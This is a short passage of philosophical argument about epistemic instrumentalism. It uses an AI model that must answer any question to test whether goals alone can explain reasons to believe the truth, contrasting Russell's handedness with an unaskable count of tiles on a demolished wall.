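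An AI assistant that has to answer whatever people ask could be asked about Russell's handedness at any time, so the truth about it bears on the assistant's goal just as it bears on the biographer's. An instrumentalist can easily explain why the assistant should believe what the photographs show. But if the assistant also has a record of how many tiles were on a wall that has since been demolished, and is certain that nobody will ever ask for the number, its goal gives it no more reason to believe the right number than a wrong one.
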